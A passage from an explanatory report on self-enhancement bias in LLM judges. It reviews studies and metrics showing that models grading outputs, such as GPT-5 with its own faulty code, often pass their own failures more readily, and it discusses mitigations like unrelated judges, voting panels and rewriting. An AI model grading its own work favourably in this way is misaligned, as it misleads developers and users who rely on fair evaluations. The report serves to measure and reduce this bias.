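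The regression assumes that the third party's scores capture everything that legitimately affects the judge's. If those scores are noisy, *s* will usually come out too small. Suppose the judge's own reports deserve ten points more than the others, but *s* is 0.7 when it should be 1. The regression then attributes seven points to quality and three to bias, even though there is no bias. This penalises judges that write better reports. Expert verdicts on a few criteria are noisy in the same way, so averaging many of them helps.

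Comparing **equal-quality pairs** avoids having to estimate how much quality should affect the score. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

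The judge then compares its own answer with an equally good one twice, with the order reversed the second time. Yang and colleagues measure how often it picks its own answer both times. They also show it equally good answers by two other models, one of which they have chosen in advance as the target, and measure how often it picks the target both times. The bias is the first rate minus the second.

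Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the target, a bias of +30.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. The method can therefore detect judges that underrate their own answers as well as judges that overrate them.

This test of bias depends on the answers being equally good. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.658 and differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 threshold. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping matched the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs. That is a good result, because Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen close cases. But many supposedly equal pairs must still contain a better answer, and a judge that correctly prefers its own answer in those pairs will look biased.

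Subtracting the second rate probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. When either answer in a pair can be the target, the longer answer is the target about half the time, so a preference for length cancels out of the second rate. It does not cancel out of the first rate if the judge itself always writes long answers. The subtraction does correct for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but the result still includes the judge's preference for its own usual style, whether or not it recognises the answer as its own.

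### Separating bias from poor judgment

A judge can also appear biased because it judges poorly. Suppose a weak model picks at random between its own poor answers and a strong model's good ones. It will choose its own half the time. If the gold judges choose those answers only 10% of the time, the weak model gets a DBG score of 40 points despite having no preference for itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measure how much of the apparent self-preference comes from this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and record the probability that the judge votes for it over a better answer. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, leave the better answer in place, and measure again:

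self-preference = probability of choosing its own bad answer − probability of choosing another model's bad answer

Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers to maths problems 54.1% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34.1% of the time. Only the 20.0-point difference could be self-preference, and it is based on just 20 problems. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time but other models' wrong answers more often, so its self-preference was −5.1 points.

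Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still had a substantial preference for their own bad answers, while others preferred other models' bad answers. The average combines both groups, so it doesn't apply to every judge.

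The baseline can reverse which judges look most biased. Chen and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen2.5 against Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. Roytburg and colleagues later applied their baseline to it, though possibly to different pairs of answers.

| Judge | DBG score | Votes for its own inferior answers | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
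| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.6 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model votes for inferior answers about half the time, as random guessing would, whoever wrote them. The larger models choose inferior answers less often but are more likely to do so when the answer is their own. Yet the smallest model is by far the most biased by the DBG score, so a developer who relied on that score would try to correct the model's favouritism instead of its inability to judge which answer is better.

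Roytburg and colleagues assume that the replacement answer is as bad as the judge's own and no easier to reject. This is not always true, because a judge may accept its own mistake for the same reason it made it. A judge that is wrong about how IFFIm uses donors' pledges will approve any memo with the same error, including its own. The team checked the assumption by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and also by using only models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

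The same control would work for professional reports. On the criteria that experts say both o3 and Grok 4 failed, one could check whether an OpenAI judge passes o3 more often than it passes Grok 4. A judge from an unrelated developer should also grade the same reports, in case o3's failures are harder to spot. The public half of ProfBench already includes the necessary expert verdicts.

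## How large the bias is in rubric grading, and what drives it

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described this bias in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and called it self-enhancement bias. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed another explanation the same year. They found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text that a model can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so it could favour that writing without recognising it as its own.

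Some of the early evidence held up poorly when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment with their control for poor judgment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on the accuracy of those labels.

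### Twelve judges on three benchmarks

The early studies had judges compare or score whole answers. Pombal and colleagues ran the first systematic test with yes-or-no criteria. They had each of 12 models from five families grade the outputs of all 12, including its own.

- On IFEval, the instruction-following test, a program supplies the correct verdicts.
- LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues used 177 of them and turned each hidden unit test into a criterion, so the judge had to work out whether the code would pass. Running the tests gives the correct verdict.
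- HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective. Its reference verdicts in this study came from a majority vote of five models, not from physicians.

The table shows each judge's HSPP ratio (its false-pass rate on its own outputs relative to unrelated models' outputs), with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
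| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
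| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

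Objective criteria don't prevent the bias, since eight of the 12 judges favour their own code by more than chance would explain. On HealthBench, six judges favour themselves, four are harder on themselves than on others, and two show no clear difference. A judge's bias can also change direction between tasks. Llama 4 Maverick favours its own code, but on HealthBench it wrongly passed only 17.0% of its own failures, compared with 24.1% of other models'.

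GPT-5's ratio is 20 mainly because it rarely passes other models' failures. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38.0%. On the ten unrelated models' programs, it wrongly passed 252 of 17,722 failures, an average of 1.9% per model. Its own code fails only about 6% of the tests, so the extra false passes add about 2 points to its score. Llama 4 Scout's ratio is just 1.17, but its extra false passes add almost 6 points, because its code fails about half the tests and it wrongly passes 79% of those failures, compared with 68% of other models'.

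The interval around 20 is probably too narrow, because the 337 failures come from at most 177 programs.

### Points gained on HealthBench

Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on HealthBench scores, using the panel's scores as the reference and removing each judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B over-graded itself by 10.9 points and the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, and it under-graded GPT-5 by 12.5 points. GPT-5 over-graded itself by 4.6 points, and a bias of that size could easily change the order of leading models.

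But five of the 12 judges under-graded themselves, and over-grading tends to be higher for weak generators, as it is in ProfBench's bias index. This probably explains why Scout, whose HealthBench answers scored lowest, gains 2.6 points from its own grading even though its ratio is only 0.80. Gemma 3 4B also writes weak answers, and several unrelated judges over-graded it by 3 to 5 points, so not all of its 10.9 points are favouritism. GPT-5 wrote the best answers, which should have lowered its figure, so its 4.6 points are the stronger evidence of bias.

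The panel consisted of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These five models were also among the judges being tested, so they helped set the standard they were measured against. When Pombal and colleagues removed the judge's family from the panel, gpt-oss-120b's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while most of the other ratios barely changed. This check would not reveal a preference that all five panel members shared but physicians did not.

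### Rubrics, scores and comparisons

Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open-weight models grade IFEval in other formats, leaving out GPT-5 and the two Claude models because of the cost. Self-preference was much stronger when the judge compared two outputs than when it graded one at a time. They suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for the judge to recognize its own text. The bias was about the same whether the judge gave a verdict on each criterion or a single score.

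In every format the judge saw the same list of criteria, and the single score was the fraction of them that the output met. Asking about the criteria separately didn't remove the bias, and asking about one criterion per call gave slightly more bias than asking about all of them at once. Because every format used the criteria, the test doesn't show whether a rubric is better than an unguided score out of ten.

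Newer models show the same preference when they rank answers side by side. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them. The answers were anonymous and appeared in random order. The table compares how each judge treated its own answers with how the other seven judges treated them.

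| Judge | Places higher in its own ranking | Difference in its own score | Average rank from all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 1.89 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 4.39 |
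| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 6.99 |

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. Unlike scores, rankings correct for a judge that is harsh with everyone.

Claude Opus 5's figure of 0.97 is close to the highest it could have been, although it looks moderate. The other judges already ranked Opus 5's answers about second on average, and Opus 5 ranked them first almost every time.

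Ansari and colleagues got nearly the same result without the five qualities (1.26 places, on 100 of the questions), and conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. That conclusion is too strong, because five broad qualities are very different from ProfBench's specific criteria, and the judges could ignore their own scores when they ranked the answers. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers either, so a judge that was right when the other seven were wrong would look biased.

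There is less evidence on the latest models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for nine biases, but not for self-enhancement, because the study centres on models that return only probabilities and so have no answers of their own to favour.

### Is the judge's own work simply better?

A model that judges well usually writes well, so it may have good reason to prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on maths, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. The more accurate models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was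 correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own.

But in the maths cases where Qwen's answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. These cases were rare because Qwen made few mistakes. A judge's preference for its own work can therefore be mostly justified overall and still distort grades on the reports it got wrong.

Roytburg and colleagues' control removes part of this effect, because strong judges often accept other models' wrong answers too. But on general knowledge, seven of the 11 judges still had a significant preference for their own wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

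In rubric grading, the HSPP ratio counts only failed criteria, but a strong model's failures may still be harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the 12 judges found hard to grade, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only the tests or criteria that both had failed.

| GPT-5 compared with | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
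|---|---|---|
| All unrelated models, all failures | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shared failures | 5.45 (3.07–12.80) | 1.46 (1.32–1.62) |
| gpt-oss-120b, shared failures | 7.14 (3.92–23.52) | 1.30 (1.18–1.46) |
| Qwen3 235B, shared failures | 12.33 (6.45–39.00) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

GPT-5's preference for itself shrinks but clearly remains, while other judges' results are less robust. When Pombal and colleagues compared each HealthBench judge only with models of similar quality, Qwen3 235B's self-preference ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95 and Gemma 3 27B's from 1.10 to 1.03. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so the original comparison had understated its self-preference. On code of similar difficulty, gpt-oss-120b's ratio ranged from 1.13 in one group to above 7 in another, with wide intervals.

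In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four older open-weight model families and never let a judge grade its own text. Judges still gave their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. On 248 pairs where two people had agreed on a verdict, controlling for that verdict did not reduce the family effect. But the two people agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they looked at, so their verdicts are a rough measure of quality.

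None of these checks rules out that GPT-5 passes its own bad code because it misreads the problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it grades it. Whether this counts as bias can be disputed, but it matters little to someone choosing between GPT-5 and Claude, because GPT-5's score is too high either way.

### What makes a judge favour its own work

Pombal and colleagues tested self-recognition by asking the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, and on IFEval the difference was too small to be clear.

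The code result is striking, but it is unclear whether judges are lenient with a program because they identify it as their own, or identify it as their own because it looks correct. A useful test would be whether judges are equally lenient with other models' programs that they mistake for their own.

When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its author, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Judges therefore seem to respond mainly to something in the text rather than to being told who wrote it.

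**Familiar text** is a plausible cause of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61% but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues found less support for the idea. Even among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 on code and 1.03 on HealthBench.

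The two results may be compatible. Even within that top quarter, a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable, so the grouping doesn't fully control for familiarity. Awuni and colleagues also used direct comparisons, where self-preference is stronger. Their judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues, who devised the DBG score, is evidence that wording contributes to the bias. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. Among Llama 3.1 models without chat training, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the 8B model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B model. Because these models showed the bias without chat training, that training can't be its only source.

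**Length** has a less consistent effect. In Pombal and colleagues' data, the ratio on code rose from 0.90 for each judge's shortest outputs to 5.32 for its longest, perhaps because errors are harder to find in long programs. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no trend. Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference on unusually long answers to single questions, but more on unusually long conversations.

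The size of the bias also depends on the criterion and the conversation's topic. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts to find where judges especially favoured their own output. Criteria that describe a fault raised the odds of an undeserved favourable verdict by 8% more on the judge's own output than on other outputs. Topic had a larger effect. The odds were about twice as high for emergency referrals and global health, and 6.5 times as high for communication, although the interval for communication runs from 1.1 to 38.

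Pombal and colleagues take this as a sign that subjective topics are more vulnerable. The evidence is mixed, because when they classified criteria by what each one tests, those on communication quality showed no more self-preference than those on accuracy. There is not yet good reason to assume that the factual criteria for an investment memo are less prone to self-preference than the stylistic ones.

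A judge may also favour models trained on synthetic data it produced, which is how Pombal and colleagues describe a finding that Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) call *preference leakage*. A model trained on reports written by gpt-oss-120b might therefore score too high on ProfBench, even though nobody would class the two models as related. Leakage would also make the HSPP ratio too low, because the judge would be favouring some of the "unrelated" models in the denominator too.

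### Whether more reasoning helps

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least often when they reasoned at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and got inconsistent results. Some Qwen models showed more self-preference after reasoning.

Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-enhancement bias in rubric grading. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with low reasoning effort. Its bias ratio also rose, from 0.98 at the default setting to 1.56 at low effort and 1.63 at high effort. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting, with intervals too wide to show a trend.

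A judge can make fewer mistakes and still have a higher ratio. For example, if reasoning cuts its false-pass rate from 40% to 10% on other models' outputs and from 40% to 16% on its own, its ratio rises from 1 to 1.6. Reasoning probably removes careless errors more easily than misunderstandings that the judge shares with the generator.

ProfBench offers some evidence on reports. Wang and colleagues ran several OpenAI judges at three levels of effort. The table compares each judge's grades with the experts' and shows how many points more generous the judge was to OpenAI's o3 than to DeepSeek R1.

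| Judge | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that more thinking may increase self-enhancement bias. The pattern is clear for three of the smaller or open models, absent for GPT-5 and reversed for o3. Only OpenAI's judges ran at several effort levels, so we can't tell whether extra reasoning makes them favour a related model or makes any judge score o3's style higher. Raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to low instead cut o3's advantage from 5.1 points to 1.8. More effort therefore doesn't reliably reduce bias.

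### Why ProfBench finds so little bias in gpt-oss-120b

ProfBench's official judge, gpt-oss-120b, has a bias index of 0.5 points. Pombal and colleagues found that the same model wrongly passed GPT-5's failures more often than unrelated models' failures on all three benchmarks. Most of the apparent conflict between these results disappears when both are expressed in points. The last column below estimates how much the extra false passes add to GPT-5's score, weighting every criterion equally and ignoring false fails.

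| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b's family ratio | Points added to GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.50 (1.00–2.16) | 0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.95 (7.76–10.29) | 1.5 |
| HealthBench | 1.10 (1.05–1.14) | 0.2 |

GPT-5 fails few criteria, so even a ratio of almost 9 adds little to its score. The bias index also offsets false passes against false fails. When Pombal and colleagues measured net HealthBench scores, gpt-oss-120b under-graded GPT-5 by 2.0 points and itself by 1.1, relative to how it graded the other models.

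A bias of this size could go unnoticed in ProfBench. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly passed 20% of the criteria that unrelated models' reports fail, then at the HealthBench ratio of 1.10 it would wrongly pass 22% of the criteria that o3's reports fail. The reports fail about half of their criteria, so o3 would gain about one point, which is less than the standard error of the difference between two generators' averages (about 1.9 points).

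The studies differ in other ways too. ProfBench's reference verdicts come from human experts, whereas the HealthBench panel included gpt-oss-120b, which hid some of that model's self-preference. ProfBench's judge uses low effort for most finance and consulting criteria, and its index is 3.0 when it uses high effort for all criteria. The criteria also differ greatly, from checking whether a memo mentions a liquidity policy to predicting whether a program will pass a hidden test.

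Which models wrote the graded reports may matter most. ProfBench's experts did not grade any reports by GPT-5, which has the top score when models work from the source documents, so nobody has measured gpt-oss-120b's bias on GPT-5's reports. GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.6 points, so a bias of one or two points would not change the winner, but it could change the order of models that are closer together. Expert verdicts on GPT-5's reports for the 40 public tasks would be a good first check.

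## Reducing self-enhancement bias

Several methods can reduce self-enhancement bias without more paid expert verdicts. They range from picking a different judge, which may cost nothing, to changing how the judge processes a report.

### Using a judge from outside

A judge can't favour its own model family if no model from that family is being compared. A bank choosing between GPT and Claude to write its memos can use Gemini as the judge, often with no loss of accuracy. ProfBench's most accurate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro (macro-F1 79.2), was unrelated to the OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek models whose reports it graded. If Wang and colleagues had also included reports from Google's models, the most accurate unrelated judge they tested would have been Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, at 77.6.

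Public leaderboards soon run out of judges from developers whose models they don't rank. The 23 agents in *SLR-Eval*, the benchmark of software design reviews, come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. A judge from any other developer would probably be weaker, and that developer may also want its models ranked. There may be no fully independent judge anyway, because developers use similar training data and sometimes train on another model's output. Pombal and colleagues say that how to define and measure this relatedness is an open question.

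A judge can also treat generators unequally when it is related to none of them. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 12B over-graded Llama 4 Scout by 5.9 points and under-graded GPT-5 by 8.1, relative to its average for all generators. It is related to neither model, so much of this gap probably comes from poor judgment. A weak judge unrelated to the models being ranked could therefore distort the ranking more than a strong judge related to one of them.

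### Choosing a judge by its measured bias

When every candidate judge is related to a model on the list, one can measure each one's bias and pick a judge with little, as Wang and colleagues did with ProfBench's bias index. Anyone can test a new judge this way for the cost of one run over the public pairs. But the index is mainly useful for ruling out the worst judges. A judge that treats ProfBench's three generators equally may still favour a newer model from its own family.

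Yang and colleagues didn't need experts for their equal-quality pairs. Using two models to score the 2,000 answers cost $77.81, compared with their estimate of $5,000 to $7,500 for human graders. They also tested whether each judge could pick the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no bias (−0.1 percentage points) but picked the better answer only 51% of the time, so its results on both tests were about what random guessing would produce.

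Only three of the 20 models, DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear 48B, got at least 80% of these easy choices right and had a bias of no more than 8 points in either direction. The 80% threshold is rough, because each judge saw only 100 pairs. DeepSeek passed with 82 and Llama 3.1 8B failed with 77, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Relying on a published bias figure is also risky. Yang and colleagues report an overall bias of 12.4 points for the thinking version of Qwen3 235B, but biases of 33.6, 46.6 and 54.0 points on the three task types that make up 86% of their questions. It is hard to see how those figures could average 12.4. A developer who plans to use a judge on investment memos should measure its bias on that kind of document.

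### Splitting one mark into many verdicts

Pombal and colleagues found about as much self-preference when judges gave a separate verdict on each criterion as when they gave a single score based on the same criteria. One might expect separate verdicts to reduce the bias, because a judge that favors a memo's familiar layout must still find specific content, such as a sentence about liquidity.

Using more criteria reduces random error but not favouritism. If a judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random, the standard error of one report's score is about 8 points with 31 criteria and 4.5 points with 100. Now suppose a judge wrongly passes an extra 5% of the criteria that its own model family's reports fail, and those reports fail half of their criteria. Their scores rise by 2.5 points whether the rubric has 31 criteria or 100.

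Splitting the judgement into separate criteria may help more when the judge compares two answers. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes slightly increased it.

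Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9, so the other three models must have improved by only about 10% to 20%. The paper describes the baseline both as one choice between the answers and as separate scores out of ten, so it is unclear what the five choices replaced. The test used answers to everyday questions, and the method requires more output from the judge. A rubric like ProfBench's already splits grading into much narrower judgments, so five broad choices would probably add little.

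### Voting

In a panel, several judges grade the same report and the majority decides each verdict. Pat Verga and colleagues proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Their panel of three small models from different families did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' families and cost less than a seventh as much. The saving came from using small models, since a panel of three large models costs about three times as much as one of them.

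Suppose that three judges each wrongly pass 20% of failed criteria, and that their errors are independent. The panel makes a false pass when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

Now suppose that one judge wrongly passes 40% of the failures in its own family's reports. Its vote decides the result only when the other two disagree, which happens 32% of the time, so the panel's false-pass rate on those reports rises by 0.32 × 20 = 6.4 points, to 16.8%. Voting therefore reduces the family's advantage in false passes from 20 points to 6.4.

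Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different families, each of which also voted on its own outputs. For each model's outputs, the table compares the HSPP ratio when that model judges alone with the ratio when the panel judges. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

| Generator | IFEval, own judge | IFEval, panel | Code, own judge | Code, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
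| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |

On code, the ratio fell by a statistically significant amount for every model except Qwen. On IFEval, no individual change was statistically significant. The interval for GPT-5's change runs from −1.49 to 0.69, so the test could have missed a large improvement. HealthBench has no such comparison because a panel supplied its reference verdicts.

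### Why the panel still favoured GPT-5's code

GPT-5's own vote probably explains part of the remaining ratio of 4.18. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick judged code poorly, wrongly passing 51% and 58% of other families' faulty programs, respectively. When both pass a faulty program, it needs only one more vote to pass. GPT-5 passes 38% of its own faulty programs but only 1.9% of other families'.

A rough calculation from the five judges' error rates, assuming their errors are independent, gives the panel a false-pass rate of about 20% on GPT-5's code and 8% on other families' code. GPT-5's vote alone would account for this ratio of 2.5. By this estimate, the panel is also much worse than GPT-5 at catching faults in other models' code, which would partly explain why the ratio fell.

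Pombal and colleagues say that panels reduce self-preference mainly because their judges are accurate, and to a lesser extent because the judges come from different model families. The weakness of Gemma and Llama makes this plausible, but the paper's regression doesn't show it. The regression covers 2,497 possible panels, but it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their majority vote. It also associates more accurate judges with higher ratios.

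**Shared errors** probably account for some of the rest. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 generators had failed, so any pass from a judge was a mistake. The judges tended to pass the same failures. Krippendorff's alpha, which would be about zero if their mistakes were independent, was 0.15 on code and 0.31 on IFEval, though the IFEval figure comes from only 60 items.

In the three-judge example, suppose that the judges all give the same verdict 30% of the time, because the same features mislead them, and err independently otherwise. Each still has a false-pass rate of 20%. The panel's rate is now

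0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10.4% = 13.3%

Shared errors make the panel less accurate, but they favour a generator only if they are more common on its reports. Suppose 10% of a strong model's failures are subtle enough to fool every judge. A single judge would wrongly pass 28% of that model's failures and 20% of other models', a ratio of 1.4. If the judges' errors on the remaining failures are independent, a panel would wrongly pass 19.4% and 10.4%, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio rises because voting reduces independent errors but not shared ones, even though no judge favours any model.

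More recent judges also share errors. SLR-Eval's panel consists of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each judges every criterion three times. Using the majority of these nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised agreement with the two human reviewers by about one percentage point, from 91.3% to 92.4% for one and from 88.5% to 89.7% for the other. Where the two reviewers agreed, the panel differed from them on 32 criteria, and each time it withheld credit they had given. More votes from judges that are all too strict would not correct this.

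### Leaving out the family's judge

An obvious way to reduce self-enhancement bias is to ignore a judge's votes on reports by models from its own family. This would be useful in SLR-Eval, where 20 of the 23 agents are from the same family as a judge. Claude Opus 5.5 is both a judge and the top agent, with a score of 0.447. Favouritism is unlikely to explain its lead, because the best agent from another developer scored only 0.304. But the gap is much smaller between Claude Fable 5.1 (0.250) and Grok 4.6 (0.254), both at medium effort, and no judge is from Grok's family. Recalculating Fable's score without the Claude judge's votes could change the size of that gap and would require no new verdicts.

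Leaving out one of three judges can produce tied votes, so it is easier to average the remaining two judges' scores. A less obvious problem is that different reports then have different judges, some more lenient than others.

In ProfBench, GPT-4.1 gave reports 5.0 points too many on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 2.7 too many, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 7.3 too few. If each judge were equally lenient with every generator, an OpenAI report graded by Claude and Gemini would score 2.3 points too low, and an Anthropic report graded by GPT-4.1 and Gemini would score 3.9 points too high. Excluding judges from the report's own vendor to avoid self-enhancement bias would therefore have given Anthropic an advantage of about 6 points over OpenAI.

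Correcting this doesn't require experts. All three judges grade some reports by unrelated generators, such as DeepSeek and Grok, and the differences between the judges' average scores show their relative leniency. Here, GPT-4.1 would turn out to be about 12 points more lenient than Claude. A program can then subtract the difference before averaging the judges' scores. The correction assumes that a judge is similarly lenient with strong and weak reports, so the unrelated generators should be about as good as the ones in the main comparison.

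### Dropping criteria that divide the judges

Pombal and colleagues found that removing the criteria on which judges disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. The reduction is partly inevitable, because if a rubric keeps only criteria on which every judge gives the same verdict, no judge can score its own reports higher than the other judges do. The verdicts they agree on could still be wrong.

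The procedure requires running several judges on some sample reports, after which a single judge can use the shortened rubric. But the rubric may lose many of its criteria. A similar filter used by Luan and colleagues removed about three quarters of theirs, probably including many about insight, which is a large part of what a client pays for in an investment memo.

Dropping criteria can also raise a score when the report hasn't improved. The illustrative IFFIm memo's score would rise from 76.9% to 100% if the author dropped the one criterion it failed.

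Asking the author to clarify a disputed criterion is usually better than dropping it. If the author drops it, the program must drop it for every generator. Otherwise, generators would be graded on different criteria, and a generator would lose fewer points for mistakes that the judges disagreed about.

### Rewriting the reports

A model can also rewrite every report in the same style before the judge sees it, so that the judge cannot reward wording typical of its own model family. When Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of answers, it removed more than half of the measured bias in two Llama models, but some remained in both.

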